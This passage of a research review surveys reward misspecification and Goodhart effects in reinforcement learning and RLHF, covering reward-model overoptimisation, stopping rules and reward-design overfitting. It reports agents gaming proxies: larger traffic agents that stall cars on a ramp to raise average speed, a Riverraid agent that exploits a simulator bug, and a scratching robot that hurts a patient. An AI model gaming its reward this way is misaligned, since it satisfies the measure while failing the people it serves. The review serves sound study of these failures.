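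Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this happens in general. If V and X are independent, the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, then raising the required score without limit brings the expected intended return back to the average of an unselected candidate. If the tail of the error is light enough and V has no upper limit, the expected intended return grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise found that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy. They distinguish a weak effect, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong one, in which it is harmful.

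Kwa and his co-authors were mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train a language model to score highly on it. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. They hope that a policy close to the starting model will keep producing outputs that the reward model scores accurately.

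The KL penalty may not work when rewards are heavy-tailed. A policy can behave like the starting model nearly all the time but occasionally produce an output with an enormous score. If it gives outputs scoring above t a total probability of c/t, these add about c to its average score. For a fixed c, the KL divergence from the starting model shrinks to zero as t grows. The policy can therefore get a high proxy return with almost no penalty, while its intended return may be no better than before.

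The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling with 7 billion, did not seem to have this weakness. Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences generated by a language model looked roughly normal, though its scores for random sequences were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for inputs with very high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring input 1 per cent of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points, very little for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them. The favourable theorems also assume that error and quality are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption in its formalisation.

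### Goodhart's law and its mechanisms

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the effect into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial kinds.

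Selecting the winner from 100 candidates is a case of regressional Goodhart, which arises whenever the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and says this kind of Goodhart is apparently the easiest to beat. An evaluator who knows the two variances can correct for it by halving the winner's score.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the agent outside the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. Gao and co-authors imagine a reward model trained only on examples where longer answers are better. It keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping. This kind is harder to anticipate because no correction based on ordinary answers will reveal where the relation ends.

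Causal Goodhart can also involve answer length, but for a different reason. If good answers are long because they are informative, padding an answer raises its score without changing its quality. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent actively manipulates the proxy. In 2022, Gao and co-authors did not expect to see this in their experiments because their models were too weak, and they warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

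### Nine wrong rewards and agents of increasing capability

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do more damage when trained on the same wrong reward. They used four simulated tasks: controlling autonomous cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks, trained agents on each, and evaluated the agents by the reward they had designated as the true one. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

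| Task | Intended reward | Error in the proxy | Did the intended return fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Speed counted only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
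| Epidemic | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Health cost too small | No | No |
| Epidemic | Same | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Movement term too small | No | No |
| Riverraid | Same | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Low cost to the patient | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

Intended return fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of them it fell abruptly at some network size. In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Networks above a certain size learned to stop their cars on the ramp. This let the more numerous highway cars drive faster, so average speed rose, but the average commute became longer because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

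An evaluator who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of the change in their proxy or intended returns, and would have predicted further success for larger networks by extending the trend. Pan and co-authors tried to detect problematic policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they tried did little better than chance on at least one of the five test sets.

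The kind of error also seems to matter. Three of the four proxies that only gave a term the wrong weight did no harm as networks grew, whereas four of the five that replaced, omitted, added or narrowed something did. The experimenters chose these nine cases, which are too few to establish a rule and don't show how often rewards fail in practice. One entry in the table is also open to dispute. The larger insulin agents reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall when the experimenters priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. This counts as a failure only if the patient cares more about cost than health risk, and many patients would probably prefer the lower risk.

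Network size was one of several measures of capability. Finer control over a car's acceleration lowered the intended return while leaving the proxy return about the same. Better testing for infections had a similar but slight effect in the epidemic task. In an Atari experiment where the proxy penalised jerky movement too little, longer training first raised the intended return and then lowered it. That proxy appears to be the one the table lists as harmless, so a reward that passes a test with larger networks can still fail one with longer training.

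### How much optimisation is too much?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the turning point more precisely. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, the gold score, as the intended reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers held back 10 per cent of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

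They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, much like the company with its 100 candidates. The other method was reinforcement learning. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 nats at n = 100. The gold scores fitted two formulas:

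Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy has a score of 0 by definition. The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β how fast the gain declines; each method has its own values. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and falls back to 0 at d = 4.

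Gao and co-authors proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The fall in the gold score also rules out the simplest explanation, independent normal errors like those in the company's choice among 100 candidates, because with such errors the intended return should keep rising with the proxy return. Gao and co-authors attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

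Their result on capability seems to conflict with that of Pan and co-authors. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The experiment compared only two sizes, so this is weak evidence. But the two studies may be compatible. A larger network does harm if it finds behaviour that a smaller one could not, and in this experiment both models could apparently find much the same flaws.

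KL divergence is an imperfect measure of optimisation. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to have the same effect, so a safe limit for one method does not carry over to the other. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score attainable at a given divergence; it acted like stopping early. The experiment also does not account for any difference between the labels and what people really want.

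Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of success.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the amount of data and the amount of optimisation work together. Its experiments use a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained from models of 0.6 to 4 billion. Performance grows roughly in proportion to

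√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. The fit is close, with an R² of 97 to 99 per cent. Gao and co-authors' curves turn down, while this one levels off, but on both accounts extra optimisation eventually stops paying. More data raises the ceiling very slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only about 41 per cent.

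### Why the intended return turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for the turning point in the curves, based on the geometry of decision processes. As before, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. In a finite environment, the possible points fill a solid with flat sides, and its corners are deterministic policies. Each reward function corresponds to the direction in this space in which its return rises fastest.

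Suppose training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the intended reward is less than 90 degrees, both returns rise at first. Eventually the path meets a side of the solid and has to turn along it. The new direction still raises the proxy return, but it may lower the intended one.

A delivery robot shows how optimising a reward can make it a worse measure. Its engineers give it 1 point per delivery and 1 point per kilometre driven, but the intended reward gives 1 point per delivery and subtracts half a point per kilometre. At first the robot makes 4 deliveries and drives 4 kilometres a day, so its proxy return is 8 and its intended return is 2. Training increases deliveries and distance equally until the robot makes all 10 deliveries that customers have ordered and drives 10 kilometres. The proxy return is now 20 and the intended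 return is 5. After that, only the distance can grow. At 20 kilometres, the most the battery allows, the proxy return has risen to 30 and the intended return has fallen to 0.

Some turns are harmless, but the risk of harm grows as training continues. Along the steepest path, each further step adds less proxy return for the same distance moved, so the path points further away from the proxy's direction. A step nearly at right angles to the proxy can easily lower the return under a reward that differs only slightly from it.

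Karwowski and co-authors measured how often the intended return rises and then falls in randomly generated settings. They used small gridworlds, random decision processes and tree-shaped environments, with random pairs of intended and proxy rewards. The rise and fall occurred in 19.3 per cent of their 30,400 cases. This figure depends on how they drew the rewards and environments, so it isn't the failure rate of rewards that people write.

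The same geometry gives a rule for stopping. Let θ be the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the intended reward, and φ the angle between the proxy and the current direction of movement. The intended return might be falling if θ + φ exceeds 90 degrees. This is equivalent to stopping when

gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin(θ) × |R|

where |R| is the length of the proxy reward vector, after removing the parts that do not affect the ranking of policies. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy return is rising at less than half the greatest possible rate.

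In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall in every case, but it also lost on average between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any plausible reward might fall. In the delivery robot example, the proxy and intended rewards are about 72 degrees apart, and with that angle the rule stops training at 10 deliveries and 10 kilometres, just before the damage. But if each kilometre had really been worth half a point, perhaps because the robot carries advertising, the intended return would have been 15 at the stopping point and 20 at the end, so stopping would have lost a quarter of it. The engineers can't tell the two situations apart from the proxy alone, and the guarantee no longer holds if their estimate of θ is too small.

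Readers of the blog post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, about the paper of the same name, objected that the paper's angle hides the real difficulty. John Wentworth argued that a proxy which is nearly right everywhere is fairly safe to optimise, and that the standard disasters involve proxies that fail completely in some region. His example was the British reward for dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes. One of the researchers replied that the angle weights all states and actions uniformly, while people judge a proxy by the situations they actually see. Two rewards can therefore look close under ordinary behaviour and be far apart by the paper's measure. Another reader doubted that language-model training resembles steepest ascent, which is a fair reason not to apply the rule directly to language models.

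### A reward is validated only for some policies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving. A correlated proxy is one that correlates positively with the intended reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower intended return than the base policy.

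The merging cars fit this definition. When people drive normally, higher average speeds correlate with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. An agent that blocks the ramp breaks this correlation and has a lower intended return than typical human driving. The definition is narrower than hackability, which requires only that the proxy and intended rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It also excludes the winner among the 100 candidates if the base policy is an average candidate, because the winner is better than average even though its score overstates its quality.

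Over whole days instead of single steps, the delivery robot's proxy and intended returns correlate perfectly before training, but this correlation is misleading. The untrained robot drives 1 kilometre per delivery. On days with 2, 4 and 6 deliveries, its proxy returns are 4, 8 and 12 and its intended returns are 1, 2 and 3. The proxy would pass any test on these data. After full training, however, the robot drives 20 kilometres to make 10 deliveries, which gives a proxy return of 30 and an intended return of 0.

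Validating a reward on weak agents does not validate it for strong ones, because weak agents may never reach the states in which the reward is wrong. Evaluators who claim that a reward is valid should say which policies it was checked on, and a large improvement in the score is a reason to check again.

Repeating the same correlation test on the stronger agent may not reveal a drop in the intended return. Pan and co-authors computed the correlation between proxy and intended returns over 30 runs of each policy, early in training and again at the highest proxy return. The correlation was lower at the highest proxy return but usually still clearly positive, even where the intended return had dropped. It was negative only in the merging task with speed as the proxy.

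Suppose orders vary, so that the fully trained robot makes 8, 10 or 12 deliveries on different days but always drives 20 kilometres. Its proxy returns are 28, 30 and 32, and its intended returns are −2, 0 and 2. The two are again perfectly correlated, so a higher proxy return does indicate a better day for this robot. But comparing proxy returns still gives the wrong answer about whether the robot has improved since training began. To find that out, the evaluator has to measure the intended return of both policies, or a task metric close to it.

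Fresh data could also extend the range in which a learned reward is valid. Under Gao and co-authors' formula, retraining the reward model at k equal stages of optimisation would add βd log k to the final gold score. They derived this by assuming the coefficients stay the same at every stage, and left testing it to future work.

### Extremely capable agents

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the limiting case of capability, an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for its proxy. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes. In their model, an agent acting at random does little harm because it lacks the competence to do much at all, while an agent that competently pursues an arbitrary reward does great harm because most outcomes in a complex world are bad for people. They call performance catastrophic if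 it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two agents.

Their main theorem gives the least information about people's preferences, in bits, that a proxy must contain if its optimisation is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p arises because a named good outcome may turn out to be unattainable, in which case the agent needs a second, a third and so on.

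As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the level reached by pursuing an arbitrary reward, with an allowance for its spread, is 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is manageable. Marklund and co-authors suppose much larger numbers for a coding agent that maintains a company's software. They guess that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

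Much of the argument depends on these guesses and on the theorem's assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about whether another is. People's preferences are plainly not independent in this way. A second theorem lets outcomes within a group share the same value but keeps the groups independent of each other, and the paper leaves other forms of generalisation to future work. The theorems also describe a fixed reward and complete optimisation, so they do not predict what present systems will do. They do describe a situation in which tests on weak agents would be worthless, since every weak agent would pass.

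A proxy can still be useful if the agent's capability is limited. Marklund and colleagues show this in a theorem they call Goldilocks' Law. For any positive amount of information, some proxy and some degree of optimisation give a better expected result than the best uninformed policy. This holds if uninformed policies that look equally good in advance sometimes differ in their actual results. The theorem does not give a way to find the right degree of optimisation, which is also the practical difficulty with early stopping.

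### Wrong rewards that did no harm

In about four-fifths of the cases that Karwowski and co-authors tested, the true return did not fall from a peak. Their geometry explains why many wrong rewards are harmless. If the angle between two rewards is small, most turns along the sides of the solid raise both returns, and the two rewards may even have the same best policy. In simulations by Pan and co-authors, pairs of rewards with a very high correlation likewise did not lead to reward hacking.

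A proxy can also work because the agent needs the same skill to do well on both rewards. Riverraid awards points for destroying enemies and passing checkpoints. One proxy instead rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better and survived much longer, so they passed more checkpoints and their game scores rose too, even though the proxy discouraged destroying enemies.

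Some agents exploited even this harmless reward. A bug in the simulator could hold the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, and these agents used it to collect the reward for staying alive without flying anywhere.

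## Can the choice of reward decide which algorithm wins?

A comparison of algorithms can be misleading even when researchers score every agent by a correct task metric. The agents still learn from a reward function, and a reward that helps one algorithm learn may hinder another. If the researchers chose the reward while working with their own algorithm, that algorithm may win only because the reward suits it.

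Researchers often choose rewards by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, look at the result, change the reward and try again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners, and 22 of them had used trial and error on their most recent reward function. All eight driving-research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had also used it. Practitioners often change a reward to speed up learning, not to correct what it rewards. In the survey, 13 had changed a reward because the agent had stopped improving, and 7 because it had found a loophole.

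### A gridworld with a known goal

Booth and colleagues tested the consequences in Hungry Thirsty, a small gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps. On each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and eating works only if the agent is at the food and not thirsty. The agent becomes thirsty with a probability of 10 per cent on each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

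A reward function here is a list of four numbers: the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Using the task metric as the reward gives [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer might add a reward for not being thirsty, because drinking is a step towards eating.

Booth and colleagues call the combination of an algorithm, its settings and an environment a learning context. Let M(r, D) be the average task metric of agents trained with reward r in context D. A reward r₁ is overfit to context D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

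M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁), but M(r₁, all contexts) < M(r₂, all contexts)

In words, r₁ gives better agents than r₂ in the context where r₁ was tuned, but worse agents on average over the wider range of contexts. This follows the definition of overfitting in ordinary machine learning, where a model does well on its training data and badly on new data.

### Thousands of rewards, several learners

The first experiment used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns for each action in each state. Booth and colleagues trained it ten times with each of 5,196 rewards. They varied either the discount factor γ or the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience moves the estimates. They added up the task metric over all 2,000 training episodes, so a fast learner scores higher than a slow one that ends up equally good.

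They then retrained agents 1,000 times with the rewards whose results had differed most between settings. The table gives 90 per cent intervals for the average score with two of these rewards. (The method behind the intervals can produce negative values, although the metric cannot be negative.)

| Reward | Score at γ = 0.99 | Score at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | 91,486 to 106,754 | 2,312 to 17,580 |
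| [−1, −1, 0.5, −0.5] | −2,471 to 12,798 | 85,830 to 101,099 |

Even with the right task metric and plenty of runs, a researcher who used the first reward would conclude that the higher discount factor is far better, and one who used the second would conclude the opposite.

To measure how common such disagreements are, Booth and colleagues ranked all the rewards by task metric in each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is roughly the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across discount factors and learning rates, tau was between 0.04 and 0.12.

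A second experiment compared four algorithms: Q-learning, DDQN (which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network), and A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly. Training neural networks takes longer, so this experiment used only 107 rewards, all written by people. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, tau was between −0.08 and 0.13. For PPO and A2C, which are closely related, it was 0.25, meaning that about 62 per cent of reward pairs came out in the same order under both. These two also had the same best reward, the task metric itself. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN scored 232,055 and A2C scored 107.

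Some of this disorder in the rankings is probably noise. If many rewards are about equally good, ten runs cannot rank them reliably, and Booth and colleagues do not report how well two rankings from the same setting agree. Their reruns suggest that this noise matters. The reward that had ranked first at γ = 0.8 did worse over 1,000 new runs than the one that had ranked first at γ = 0.99. DDQN's average also fell to about 139,000 in 30 new runs with the reward that had worked so well for it. Both are cases of the selection effect, which makes the highest of a hundred scores overstate performance. But DDQN still clearly beat A2C in the reruns, and the reversals in the table rest on 1,000 runs per cell, so the individual reversals are stronger evidence than the near-zero correlations.

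### A correct reward can still favour one learner

One might suspect that the rewards that failed were simply wrong. Two of the rewards tested rule this out as a general explanation. For an episode in which the agent is not hungry on M steps, the undiscounted returns are

[−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]: 0.55M − 10

[−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1]: 1.1M − 200

Both rewards rescale the task metric and add a constant, so they rank every policy exactly as the metric does. Yet at γ = 0.99, the first gave a score between 90,442 and 105,710, and the second between 9,998 and 25,266. But at γ = 0.5, the second was among the three best of the 5,196 rewards in the original search.

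The likely cause is the size of the values the algorithm has to learn. At γ = 0.99, staying hungry forever is worth −5 under the first reward and −100 under the second. Estimates that start near zero must change much more under the second reward before the differences between actions become clear. At γ = 0.5, staying hungry forever is worth only −2 under the second reward.

The theorem about which reward changes preserve every ranking of policies doesn't rule out a choice of reward that favors one algorithm, because the time an algorithm needs to find a good policy also depends on the scale and timing of the rewards. A team could prove that its reward is equivalent to the intended one and still have chosen an equivalent version that suits its own algorithm.

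### What thirty practitioners did

Booth and colleagues also watched people design rewards for this gridworld. The 30 participants came from four American research universities and had all studied or used reinforcement learning. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Those whose agents finished in the top ten on the task metric would receive a $10 bonus. During training, the screen plotted this metric next to the return under the participant's own reward.

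The researchers checked whether each submitted reward was valid by computing its best policy, without any learning, and counting the steps on which an agent following that policy was not hungry. A reward passed if this count matched that of the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. With the food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were as far apart as possible, 14 passed, so 53 per cent of the participants submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. The check used each participant's own discount factor, so a few failures may be due to that choice rather than the reward.

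The usual mistake was to score how good each situation is and forget that the agent adds the scores up. The study found that 83 per cent of participants reasoned this way, and only 30 per cent mentioned accumulation. One participant assigned a reward of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1 to being both. Each number looks sensible, but the best policy is then to stay at the water and drink for ever.

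A rough calculation shows that the agent can earn more by staying at the water than by going to distant food. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. The agent walks there at 0.3 a step, eats for ten steps at 1 each until it becomes thirsty, and walks back at −1 a step. It earns 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 a step. If it stays at the water, it is thirsty on about one step in eleven and earns (10 × 0.3 − 1)/11, or about 0.18 a step. The trip often earns less than this estimate, because the agent may become thirsty on the way to the food. Another participant described this danger aloud but still submitted a reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], that keeps the agent at the water when the food is far away.

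Nearly all participants (97 per cent) added rewards for intermediate steps, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain task metric. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Booth and colleagues then retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant as having overfitted if a discarded reward scored at least 20,000 more than the submitted one with any of the three algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted. One had discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN in favour of one that scored 1,031.

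The 68 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. A difference of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes averages four steps in 200, and a participant with three discarded rewards had nine chances to reach that threshold and could have reached it by luck. The test also ignored the participant's chosen algorithm and settings, so it does not show that the submitted reward was better with them, as the formal definition requires. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, the figure fell to 46 per cent (11 of 24). The participants also had no reason to want a reward that works for every algorithm, since the bonus depended only on their own agent. That makes the result less surprising, though researchers who tune a reward to show off a new method have much the same incentive.

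Most of the participants were students, including seven undergraduates, and they had only an hour. The study also used just one small gridworld, where the right metric was known. It shows that the choice of reward can decide which algorithm wins, but it doesn't estimate how many published comparisons were decided this way.

### How tuning the reward spoils a comparison

The harm to research is easiest to see in an ablation study, in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to measure what it contributes. Suppose a team adds a component to a standard algorithm. The team tries several rewards with the full algorithm and keeps reward 1, which leads to a score of 90 on the task metric. It then removes the component, trains again with reward 1 and gets 60. The team's paper reports that the component adds 30 points.

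But the team had also tried reward 2 and dropped it, because the full algorithm scored only 85 with it. Without the component, the algorithm would have scored 88 with reward 2. If each version uses the reward that gives it the higher score, the component adds 2 points. If the team had tuned the reward on the simpler version, it would have kept reward 2, and the component would have seemed to lower the score by 3 points.

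The same thing happens when a team compares its new method with an older one. Suppose the two are equally good, and each one's score varies from reward to reward with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The team tries ten rewards with its own method and keeps the best. The expected lead is then

15.4 × (1 − ρ)

where 15.4 is the expected gain from picking the best of ten, and ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores across rewards. If a reward that is good for one method were equally good for the other, ρ would be 1 and the lead would vanish. With ρ at 0.5 it is about 8 points, and with ρ near zero, as the rank correlations in Hungry Thirsty suggest, it is about 15.

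Booth and colleagues point out that the comparison is even less fair when the reward tuned for the new method is also the measure of success.

### The same reward on other instances

The choice of test case can also change which algorithm wins, even if the reward stays the same. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a task such as controlling traffic lights is a family of tasks, one for each junction, but papers usually report results for only a few. They call this task underspecification.

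Jayawardana and colleagues trained and tested six methods on 164 junctions from Salt Lake City, weighted by how common each kind is. The score was the average delay per vehicle relative to the delay under an untuned fixed schedule, so a score below 1 is an improvement. IPPO, a reinforcement-learning method, had scored 0.84 on a single junction in Ingolstadt. Across the 164 junctions it scored 1.7, the worst of the six. The two methods that do no learning, one of them a well-tuned fixed schedule, beat the four that do. Each method could train a separate controller for every junction, so unfamiliar junctions don't explain the learned controllers' poor results. The researchers warn against judging reinforcement learning for traffic lights by these results. They found similar changes on standard control problems. On cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, four methods all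 had perfect scores on the usual version, but their scores differed across 576 variants.

A reward can also be overfit to one instance of a task. In the pendulum problem, where the agent has to swing a weight upright, the usual reward penalises the force it applies. Jayawardana and colleagues suggest that designers may tune this penalty on one pendulum, and that it may then be too severe for a heavier one. Similarly, some practitioners' rewards worked only when food and water were close together. Researchers can address this problem by testing more instances, or a sample of them if computing power is limited, but that does not help if the reward was tuned for one of the algorithms.

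### Language models that tune the reward

Language models now do much of this trial and error. In Eureka, a model writes several reward functions in code, a learning algorithm trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one using the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) puts 14 such methods into one framework and compares six of them on simulated robots. In one round on a task where a robot arm presses a button, Eureka produced eight rewards, and the success rates of the resulting agents ranged from 0 to 89 per cent.

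These methods search for the reward R that maximises

F(A(R))

where A is the learning algorithm and F the score of the agent that it produces. Since A is part of the formula, the search looks for a reward that suits this algorithm. It also looks harder than people do. Most searches in the comparison trained 40 agents, while the practitioners in Hungry Thirsty tried about four rewards each. In the example of two equally good methods with unrelated scores, raising the number of rewards from 4 to 40 would increase the false lead from about 10 points to about 22.

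Some evidence suggests that the search improves learning more than it improves how well the reward captures the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also measured the distance between each new reward and the one supplied with the environment, ignoring differences due to potential-based shaping. On ten robot-arm tasks, this distance fell significantly over five rounds in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. Being closer to the supplied reward did not predict a better agent.

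The comparison deliberately uses the same learner throughout each set of tasks. This is right for comparing the search methods, but it does not test whether the finished rewards overfit to that learner and work less well with other algorithms. The robot-arm tasks use a modest learner because a stronger one solves several of them under almost any reasonable reward. This suggests that overfitting matters less when the task is easy for the algorithms involved.

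*RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses a language model to evolve learning algorithms, and comes closer to a transfer test by running four evolved programs on nine locomotion tasks. It cautions that constants written into such a program may not suit tasks whose rewards have a different scale, so an algorithm can apparently be fitted to a reward, just as a reward can be fitted to an algorithm. But this experiment tests transfer across tasks. A test for reward overfitting would train several algorithms on rewards tuned with a different one, then compare the results with those from rewards tuned for each.

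### Fixing the task metric in advance

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards. The first states the problem and measures success. The second is a setting of the algorithm, like the learning rate, which researchers may change freely to help the agent learn. In Hungry Thirsty, every team could train with whatever reward it liked, but [0, 0, 1, 1] would be the measure of success for all of them.

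A fair comparison should also give every algorithm, including older methods and ablated versions, the same number of attempts at finding a good training reward. The team should choose the metric before it starts tuning, since otherwise it could pick the one on which its own method leads. Even Hungry Thirsty allows more than one metric. Adding up the steps without hunger over the whole of training favours fast learners, and a user who cares only about the finished agent might rank the algorithms differently.

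Some automated methods lack this safeguard. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) presents a system in which the language model derives both the reward and the performance metric from a description of the task. This saves work, but if the model misreads the description, the same mistake could affect both, and the agent would score well on a flawed metric.

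A metric fixed in advance can also be wrong. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained agents for how fully they completed the task. Their ratings agreed well with the benchmark's score on the robot-arm tasks (a rank correlation of 0.78), but the correlation was only 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots that walk or crawl. In 9 of the 67 humanoid clips, the robot earned more than three-quarters of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged its movement unnatural in all 9. The researchers then wrote two simple programs that earned a similar reward by making the robot hop while facing backwards or rock in place, so the fault lay in the reward, not in the training. Although the only two raters had helped design the study and so were not impartial, few people would count rocking in place as walking.

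The most serious case was a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. It scored poorly on a separate reward in the same simulator that was meant to represent the patient's preferences.

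## How much can be known about the intended reward?

The simulator with the scratching robot included a reward meant to represent the patient's preferences, but most tasks have no such reward. Researchers then have to infer the intended reward from what people do, which outcomes they prefer or what reward they write down. None of these kinds of evidence fully determines the intended reward, however much of it researchers collect.

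### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms look for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour of a demonstrator, such as a human driver. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recounts that Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem in 2000, already acknowledged that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Even a constant reward can, because it gives every policy the same return and so makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's.

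Excluding constant rewards does not remove the ambiguity. In the delivery example, robot A makes 10 deliveries a day with 0.2 collisions, B makes 12 with 1.0, and C makes 6 with none. Suppose a company that always makes the best choice owns all three and always sends out A. If each delivery adds 1 to the reward and each collision subtracts c, then A is the best robot only if c is between 2.5 and 20. But B is better than C if c is below 6 and worse if c is above 6, so the company's choice of A doesn't determine how B and C rank.

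To infer a reward, an algorithm needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's behaviour depends on their reward. Perfect optimality is one such model. Another common one, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people make mistakes, and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

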